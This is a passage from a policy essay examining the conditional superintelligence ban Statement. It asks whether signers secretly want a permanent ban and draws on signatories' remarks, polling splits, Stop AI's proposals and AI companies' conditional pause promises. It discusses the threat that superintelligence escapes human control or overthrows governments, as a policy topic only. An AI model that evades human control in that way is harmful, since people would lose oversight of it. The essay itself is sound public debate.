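Even signatories with similar backgrounds seem to want different things. In the release, the evangelical leader Walter Kim objects to a race to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", so such parameters might satisfy him. Johnnie Moore, another evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. A reliable control method would address the danger but not his other two objections. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also considers superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

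Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark use the word "ban" in ways that seem to conflict. Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark says in the same release that "experts want to ban it". The two descriptions are compatible if Russell is describing the route to approval and Tegmark is describing the rule that would apply today. Similarly, a new medicine is illegal to sell until a regulator approves it, but few people would call that a ban on medicine. Tegmark's description is closer to the text, however, because the Statement calls for a "prohibition" on development, which is a ban in the usual sense for as long as it lasts.

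Tegmark also says in the release that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This claim could more fairly be called misleading than the Statement could. The figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who told the institute's pollsters they supported unregulated development. If so, it includes anyone who had no opinion.

Tegmark explained his position more fully in the debate that Shapira hosted. He said he would prefer a safe superintelligence in 20 years to a sprint in three, and that the solution was to ensure that nobody may build one "before it can be controlled". These remarks place him near Anna or Boris. He stated the preference as a hypothetical ("if we could do it safely in 20 years instead"), so it doesn't commit him to thinking that 20 years would be enough. But a man privately set on a permanent ban would have had no need to mention a safe superintelligence.

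In his closing speech, however, he contrasted a future in which people keep AI as a tool with one in which they race to build superintelligence. After such a race, he said, nobody could earn money and everyone would depend on handouts. He called giving up humanity's independence in this way "incredibly unambitious". Solving the control problem would not necessarily give anyone a job, so this argument supports a much longer ban than his remark about 20 years did. Someone who heard only this speech could reasonably have thought he was advocating "never".

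In the shorter term, Tegmark seemed willing to accept less than the Statement demands. He told Ball he would be "very happy" to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case before launch that their system won't overthrow the US government. He also said a law could prohibit harmful outcomes without defining superintelligence or banning it by name. Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. If Tegmark's wishes do differ from his words, there is evidence that he wants something milder as well as evidence that he wants something harsher.

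Yampolskiy has argued for years that controlling superintelligence is impossible. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he proposed a pause that would depend on safety capabilities instead of time. He said the pause would become a permanent ban if he was right about control, and if he was wrong, developers could go ahead once they had those capabilities. He has therefore carried out the cancellation test in public, and signing a conditional ban would not conceal his view that control is impossible.

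The Future of Life Institute has also published evidence of its own pessimism. The web page that carries Hardin's press release promotes *Control Inversion*, an essay by Aguirre, the institute's executive director, on how the builders of superintelligence would lose power to it. The essay shows that the institute's leaders think control is very hard, which they have never denied. A critic could also take it as proof that they never expected anyone to meet the condition, but the essay is about the present race, so Aguirre can consistently hope for a safer kind of superintelligence later. An organisation that wanted to hide its belief that the condition would never be met would also be unlikely to advertise the essay directly beneath the announcement of its petition.

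None of these people matches David. This proves little, because his strategy depends on leaving no public evidence, and some of the more than 70,000 signers may well share his strategy. But the charge is about "the people behind the Statement", and their published comments give it little support.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Lying requires a belief, and the "we" in the Statement has no single belief about whether control is possible. Five friends can truthfully tell a host that none of them can arrive before seven, even if one of them knows that she can't come at all. A host who then sets five places would have some reason to complain about her, but not about the other four.

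The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described arrangements like this in a 1995 article on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree about what to do but not about why. They may all support a law that protects an endangered species, some because they value wild animals for their own sake and others because they want to preserve plants and animals that might yield new medicines. Sunstein thought such agreements were useful and often respectful, because people who can't settle their deepest differences still have to live under the same laws. The philosopher Jacques Maritain similarly reported that the experts who discussed human rights for UNESCO in the 1940s said they agreed on a list of rights, provided nobody asked them why.

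In the debate, Ball predicted that many signers had vaguer worries about AI than Tegmark did. Tegmark agreed and said he had found "many different reasons" when he spoke to the initial signatories. Mike Mullen, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw losing control as a national security threat, whether a foreign power or a machine overthrew the government. People from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders feared that workers would end up living on handouts. Some religious leaders saw no reason to help atheists build a new god.

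If engineers solved the control problem, Mullen's objection would largely disappear, but the other two, which are economic and religious, would remain. The second half of the Statement allows for these objections by requiring public "buy-in". People who hold them can support the Statement even if they want the ban to last forever, because they can hope that the public will keep refusing, whatever scientists conclude.

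However, people who agree to protect Sunstein's endangered species for different reasons may disagree once it has recovered and some of them want to start hunting it again. The whaling moratorium ran into this problem once scientists had a method for setting safe catches. An agreement that covers only the present can postpone the hardest disagreement until somebody meets the condition. The people who expected the ban to end may then feel that their partners deceived them, even if nobody meant to.

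Tegmark told Ball that the Statement's vagueness was deliberate, "not a bug, but a feature", because the institute was aiming for moral leadership, not legislative text. He compared it with the campaign for laws against child pornography. People could support a ban before anyone had decided whether a child meant someone under 16 or under 18, he said, and their support created the political will for experts to work out the definitions. According to Mowshowitz, Tegmark had earlier made the same point about child labour, and Ball had replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

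Tegmark is right that a petition doesn't need the precision of a statute. But his examples concern what a ban covers, while the charge concerns how long it lasts. Campaigners who disagreed about 17-year-olds still agreed about six-year-olds, so the vagueness affected only borderline cases. Anna and David disagree about the central case. If scientists reached a sound consensus on a safe design and the public approved, she would want to lift the ban and he would want to keep it, and no legal drafting could satisfy both.

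Sunstein's idea is a better defence of the signers, because it changes what a reader may fairly infer. Listeners tend to assume that a person who makes a weak demand doesn't support a stronger one. But when thousands of people with known political differences make the demand together, a sensible listener infers only that they couldn't all agree on anything stronger, which is correct. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, signed although he would have written a different statement, because he didn't want small differences to divide people who mostly agree.

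Asking for less than one wants is not dishonest either. In 1787 the founders of Britain's abolition society chose to campaign against the slave trade and leave slavery itself alone for the time being, though one of them, Granville Sharp, objected. Slave owners accused the society of secretly aiming at emancipation. Many members did hope for emancipation eventually, but their demand was sincere, and Parliament could ban the trade without abolishing slavery. The Statement could likewise have included the conditions to attract hesitant signers, as Kokotajlo supposes it did, without deceiving anyone. This would have been dishonest only if its drafters had also tried to make people believe that they would accept a safe superintelligence when they would not.

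### Counting the signatures

The defence that readers should expect a mixture of reasons works less well for the people who sign. Someone who signs can't tell whether others will cite her signature in support of Bengio's research programme or Moore's rejection of the whole project, even though she has endorsed only the sentence itself.

The Future of Life Institute says the Statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This can matter a great deal in politics, because people who worry privately may speak up once they learn that others share their worry. But the signatures can create common knowledge only of what all the signers share, which is opposition to a rush. Some of them would also oppose a slow and careful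 approach, and the word "rush" slightly obscures this by suggesting that they object to the speed.

Suppose that 40 of every hundred signers hope for a safe superintelligence, 35 are unsure, and 25 want none under any circumstances. All hundred can accept "not before there is consensus and buy-in", but only 25 would sign "never" and only 40 would sign "build it once it is safe". A campaigner could still cite all hundred in support of either position by quoting only half of the sentence.

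The Future of Life Institute headlined one of its newsletters *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, without mentioning any condition. The headline is true of the ban the signers want now, but someone who reads only the headline will probably picture 65,000 people who want superintelligence banned outright. ControlAI's Miotti created the same risk when he cited the Statement in support of an international prohibition and left out its conditions. These summaries can mislead people more than the original sentence does, because they leave out the words that let Bengio sign it.

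Campaigners could avoid much of this by always quoting the conditions with the number. The institute could also ask each signer what should happen to the ban if scientists agree that superintelligence will be built safely and the public approves, and publish the totals. Anna would say that governments should lift it, and Boris might say that it depends on the evidence. David would have to reveal his opinion, leave the answer blank or lie.

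## Whether advocates should say "never" openly

Campaigners could avoid the charge of hiding a permanent ban by openly demanding one. In October 2025, Dean Ball said he would have stayed silent if they had plainly said "never". He was replying to the writer Scott Alexander, who had defended the Statement as a declaration of values that people can reasonably make before anyone has a detailed plan.

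Mowshowitz records that Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a "conciliatory/compromise/nuance clause" to make the Statement more appealing to people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," Kokotajlo wrote. Mowshowitz agreed that most people would see the condition as conciliatory, but he suspected that Ball was mistaken about himself and would have criticised a plain "never" too, in different words.

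Mowshowitz is probably right. An outright ban would remove one of Ball's worries, since nobody would need an exemption to test whether superintelligence was safe. But Ball also fears any global body strong enough to stop everyone from building it, and a permanent ban would need that body for longer. His silence might not have helped the campaign much, since people ignore demands they think nobody will take seriously as well as those they can live with. The condition may have led Ball to object, but it also gave the drafters a sentence that Yoshua Bengio could sign.

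### A group that does say "never"

Stop AI, an American civil-resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Its members barricade the entrances of AI companies and hope to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest. In announcing a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, the group argued that nobody should ever build an AI smarter than all of humanity, because no experiment can show that it "will stay safe forever" (Stop AI, 2025).

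The first half of that sentence is true, because every experiment ends. But no experiment can show that a bridge or vaccine will stay safe forever either. The conclusion follows only if people must have evidence of permanent safety before they build something dangerous. Stop AI defends this standard by pointing out that extinction is irreversible, and it puts the burden of proving "absolute safety" on developers. No developer could meet that burden even if control were possible. Stop AI's "never" therefore doesn't depend on control being impossible, although the group believes it is.

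Stop AI's proposal includes a new federal agency whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". The group is open about its aims, but an agency chosen this way would be very unlikely to notice if the belief were wrong. If a similar panel judged whether the Statement's consensus condition had been met, it would accept no evidence as sufficient.

A proposal can be frank about how long a ban should last and still be unsound in other ways. Stop AI would destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4 and phase out any neural network trained with more than 10¹² computing operations. It compares this limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison is mistaken because the limit applies to the total operations in a training run, whereas Watson could do about 80 trillion operations every second. An ordinary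 laptop can do 10¹² operations in a few seconds, so the limit would rule out nearly every neural network in use today.

### The case for candour

People would give up possible benefits under a permanent ban, and they should know that before they support one. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's report on the Future of Life Institute's survey, found that about 67% of Americans thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% thought the same about ending disease, ageing and death. Someone who supports a ban "until it's safe" may think she is agreeing to wait for these things. Campaigners who are certain she will never get them should tell her so. The Statement requires public buy-in before anyone lifts the ban, and it would be odd to seek the public's consent to building superintelligence but not to giving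 it up.

Immanuel Kant proposed a more general test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only in secret. David, the imaginary signer who hides his certainty that control is impossible, fails. He asks for a conditional ban so that people who would refuse a permanent ban will help him get one, and they would stop helping if he announced this. Boris, who doesn't know whether anyone can control superintelligence, passes because he can explain why he wants a conditional ban without losing supporters. Clara, who is nearly certain that nobody can control it and says so in public, also passes.

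David might reply that negotiators hide their real aims all the time. A union may ask for a 10% pay rise when it would settle for 6%, and nobody thinks this is unjust. But employers expect this, so the union could admit that unions generally do it and still bargain. David's plan works only on people who don't expect him to hide his aim. If everyone assumed that campaigners who say "not yet" mean "never", the conditional wording would attract nobody.

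Kant knew that a plan can pass his publicity test and still be unjust, since a powerful enough tyrant can announce his intentions and carry them out anyway. Stop AI passes the test easily, but its plan may still be bad.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required the principles of a just society to be ones that people could publicly know and still accept. He was writing about a society's basic rules, not petitions, but a worldwide ban enforced with prison sentences is close enough to a basic rule for his test to be useful. A ban would fail the test if it stayed popular only because people underestimated how long it might last. The test applies to Boris as well as David. At the illustrative rates used earlier, someone who starts at even odds on control should put the chance that the ban will still stand after a century at 48%, so an honest campaigner in that position should say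 "not yet, and possibly never".

Two essays apply similar ideas to AI campaigners. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture, criticised people who privately want AI progress to stop, decide this is infeasible, and campaign for something milder so that others will take them seriously. These people avoid outright falsehoods, but Leahy and Alfour call their campaigning lying whenever it predictably leads others to believe something false. That is broader than the usual definition of lying, though David would be lying under either.

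The habit also makes it harder to change anyone's mind. A politician who hears only mild proposals from experts will conclude that they are only mildly worried, and will treat the few who ask for more as cranks. But the same argument counts against exaggeration, because if Boris said "never" just to sound resolute, he would also mislead people about his opinion.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, urged people to state their real beliefs. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches them to find the belief shameful. A few months later he signed the Statement, although he would have worded it differently. This was consistent with his advice, because a person can sign a compromise and still be candid elsewhere, and he had just made his opinion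 clear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

His candid opinion isn't "never" either. The book's warning is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, and MIRI's draft treaty allows for a halt that eventually ends. People who call on pessimists to admit they want a permanent ban sometimes forget that even a very pessimistic person may not want one.

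Concealment can also destroy trust. In early 2020 American health officials advised the public against buying face masks. That June Anthony Fauci, one of the government's leading advisers on the pandemic, explained that officials had worried health workers would run short of masks. Years later, critics were still citing this as a reason to distrust official advice. A campaign for a superintelligence ban would have to keep its secret for much longer. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone revealed it, it would have about an 8% chance of staying secret for 50 years. Once it came out, opponents could dismiss even sound safety objections as excuses.

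The best argument for concealment is that the stakes could justify it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could sometimes be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to recommend openly. If David is right that an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill everyone, misleading some petition signers to prevent that might seem justified. But he could be wrong about whether superintelligence can be controlled, and concealing his view would keep other people from checking his reasoning. An engineer who is equally certain that superintelligence will save billions of lives could use the same excuse to hide its dangers, and David would presumably want that engineer to be honest.

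### What "never" would cost

Nobody has surveyed the Statement's signatories about a permanent ban, so nobody knows whether most of them would reject one. But Bengio hopes for a safe superintelligence, so the institute would have misrepresented him if it had published "never" with his signature. The word would misrepresent Clara much less, because she is nearly certain that the condition can't be met, though even she might say "almost certainly never".

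Someone can call for a permanent ban on superintelligence without proving that it is uncontrollable. Many countries forbid the cloning of human babies, and plenty of people would keep those laws even if cloning became safe. The signatories who call superintelligence immoral or unnecessary can demand a permanent ban for similar reasons. But a campaigner who says "never, because nobody can ever control it" is making a claim that no one has shown to be true.

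Clara can avoid this by saying that she is 95% sure control is impossible, that she can't prove it, and that she wants an outright ban because a mistaken consensus worries her more than a missed opportunity. By the earlier break-even calculation, this is reasonable at her odds. It is much harder to justify at Boris's even odds, so his own beliefs may not support demanding an outright ban.

An overstated demand can also harm people who didn't make it. Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was glad at first that it existed, which he now thinks was a mistake. He says that opponents have for years used the letter "as a club" against anyone who warns about future AI systems, by claiming that all such people want a pause, when most don't. Opponents could use a prominent letter that said "never" in the same way against a researcher who only wants safety tests.

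Of the hundred imaginary signers, 25 would sign "never". Clara can sign the conditional sentence with the other 75 and still argue for a permanent ban under her own name. Opponents will quote her as evidence of what the whole group secretly wants. The other signers can answer by stating their own opinions just as openly.

Supporters of a bill that says "permanently" may not mean it. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but the Los Angeles Times quotes Sanders as saying, "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down.'" Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and supports the bill, thinks that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong", which is a good reason not to gamble now but doesn't imply that control is impossible. In the announcement from Sanders's office, Casar says that Congress should ban AI systems "too powerful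 to control", which would not include a superintelligence that people could control.

So critics could make the opposite charge against this bill, that some of its backers say "never" but mean "not yet". This is less serious than David's concealment, because a legislature can repeal a permanent ban when its supporters change their minds. But it shows that campaigners can't make a coalition candid just by saying "never".

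### What Americans told pollsters

The institute's own survey is the best evidence of how many people would support each kind of ban. Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. They also read about expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems as good as skilled human experts at a wide range of work.

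The widely quoted 64% combines two different answers. About 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two figures separately, and discloses that the Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the corresponding split for expert-level AI.

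| Respondents' view | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Adding the first two rows is a fair way to count the people who oppose building superhuman AI before anyone has confirmed that it is safe, since everyone who said "never" opposes that. But Hardin's press release describes the whole 64% as thinking that nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", and doesn't mention the "never" answer. Fortune (2025) repeated the figure in much the same way. A reader would naturally conclude that all of these people would accept superintelligence once scientists approved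 it, but nearly half of them had said they never would.

The words "scientific agreement" may also be an addition, since Bryson Gillette describes the answer as requiring confirmation of control and safety and doesn't mention scientists. Someone who chose that answer might have been thinking of a government test or a company's guarantee.

In a separate survey question, the same share, 64%, supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe, so the two results are easy to confuse. The table's last row shows 16%, but the institute says 5% support the status quo. The 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", so about 11% must have chosen normal business processes. Tegmark's 95% includes those people, although many of them might be content with what the companies are doing.

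Among people who scored highest on a quiz about current AI capabilities, 72% gave one of the two restrictive answers about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. The published breakdown combines the two answers, so it doesn't show whether better-informed people are more likely to want a permanent ban or only a conditional one.

Later polls don't fill the gap, because they haven't offered the two answers separately. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows mandatory safety standards beating what it calls an outright ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban beating no regulation by 63% to 17%. This ban was conditional in the sense used here, since it would last only until research proved the systems safe. It was also much broader than the Statement's,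 covering every system more powerful than today's. The 21% is therefore a poor measure of support for banning superintelligence.

Answers in the same survey depended heavily on the alternative offered. Support for banning new local data centres was 57% when the only other choice was to allow them without AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included safeguards. A campaigner who offered voters only "never" or the present race might win a majority but lose it once somebody proposed strict licensing. In another question, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. But that question didn't offer a permanent ban, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys.

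Two polls from September 2026 asked about AI more generally. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico and found that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Respondents to the CBS News poll a few days later wanted AI slowed but not stopped. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. Someone could hold those opinions and still want superintelligence banned forever.

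Stop AI says that the public "already wants AI development to stop", citing in part a 2023 poll in which 63% of voters said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes the poll, which YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute with 1,118 Americans. "Actively prevent" could mean temporarily or permanently, and it applied to superintelligence, not to AI development as a whole.

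In the only figures that separate the two positions, 30% of Americans support "never" and 34% would accept a safe superintelligence. A campaign for "never" would need more than 20 points from the second group to reach a majority, while a campaign for a conditional ban would start with both groups. This supports keeping the condition in a joint demand. But 30% is almost twice the share who would let companies go ahead without special restrictions, so advocates who want a permanent ban have less reason to be embarrassed about it than the cautious wording of most campaigns suggests.

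### The same question for the companies

AI companies also make conditional promises. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to "robustly align and control them". If superintelligence is uncontrollable in principle, OpenAI has promised never to deploy the technology it is trying to build. The statement doesn't mention this possibility.

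OpenAI's sentence is weaker than the Statement's in one important way, because it restricts deployment but not development. A company could keep the promise while building a superintelligence and running it on its own computers, and an uncontrollable system might not stay there. OpenAI would also judge its own success unless somebody else took on that role.

Other corporate promises cover development too. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta as saying in 2025 that it would "stop development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate it safely, and OpenAI as saying that it would "halt further development" in the same situation. A company that kept such a promise would have to stop for good if adequate safeguards turned out to be impossible. The charge that the Statement demands "never" while saying "not yet" would then apply to Meta's and OpenAI's promises as well.

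A petitioner who asks for a conditional ban may be hiding a wish that the condition never be met. Few people would accuse a company of that when it makes a conditional promise to pause. The usual suspicion is that a company facing a permanent halt would drop its promise and carry on, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. A company may already intend to do this when it makes the promise.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and "not let us build it". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things as well as people can. His recollection alone doesn't establish company policy. Trying to persuade the public is also not wrong in itself, but if the persuasion worked only because the company left out the possibility that nobody could control its product, it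 would fail Kant's test for the same reason that David's plan does.

A candid company would say now what it would do if control proved impossible. It might give up on superintelligence and sell narrower tools, continue its research indefinitely, or go ahead if a rival seemed about to. Investors would want to know which, because a company that gave up on superintelligence could never sell the product that justifies some of their hopes.

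### Three candid wordings

Campaigners who want to keep a condition can add words that make its likely consequences clear. One way is to have each signer state the odds:

*We call for a prohibition on superintelligence, not lifted before there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Beside our names, we state how likely we think this is ever to happen.*

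This commits signers to an opinion, not to any further policy. Clara might write 5%, Boris 50% and an optimist 80%. The signers would also have to explain themselves if the evidence changed a great deal and their numbers didn't. The organisers should publish the whole distribution, because an average can make a divided group look unsure. If 40 of the hundred signers wrote 80%, 35 wrote 50% and 25 wrote 5%, the average would be about 51%.

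Another option is to set a date for reviewing the ban:

*Governments must review the prohibition every ten years and publish their assessment of whether its condition can be met. It stays in force unless they find that the condition has been met and vote to lift it.*

Signers would commit to asking regularly whether "not yet" had become "never". They wouldn't promise to lift the ban on any particular date, and the ban wouldn't lapse if a review was late. This wording suits Boris best, because it lets him change his mind as decades pass without a solution. Clara may reasonably fear that impatient governments would use a review to end the ban wrongly. If the chance of that were 2% at each review, it would be 18% over ten reviews. She could ask that lifting the ban require a supermajority.

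Finally, the signers could say what should happen if scientists conclude that control is impossible:

*If scientists broadly agree that no method could ever reduce the risk from superintelligence to an acceptable level, the condition lapses, and governments must vote openly on a ban without one.*

Under this clause, optimists accept in advance that the answer may be "never", and pessimists accept that scientists haven't yet established that it is. The clause needs the words "acceptable level" because if it required only a proof that perfect control is impossible, someone could invoke it on the first day by citing the halting problem. Scientists could also wrongly conclude that control is impossible, so the new ban should remain open to repeal if someone later finds a method that works. Signers who hope that people will build superintelligence one day might find this clause hard to accept,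 but if they would refuse a permanent ban even after scientists had agreed that control was impossible, other supporters ought to know that.

Companies could adopt a version of the same clause. OpenAI could promise not to build or deploy superintelligence if scientists reached this conclusion. The promise would restrict the company only if its researchers are wrong in believing they can solve the problem. In that case it would commit the company to "never", as everyone would have known from the start.
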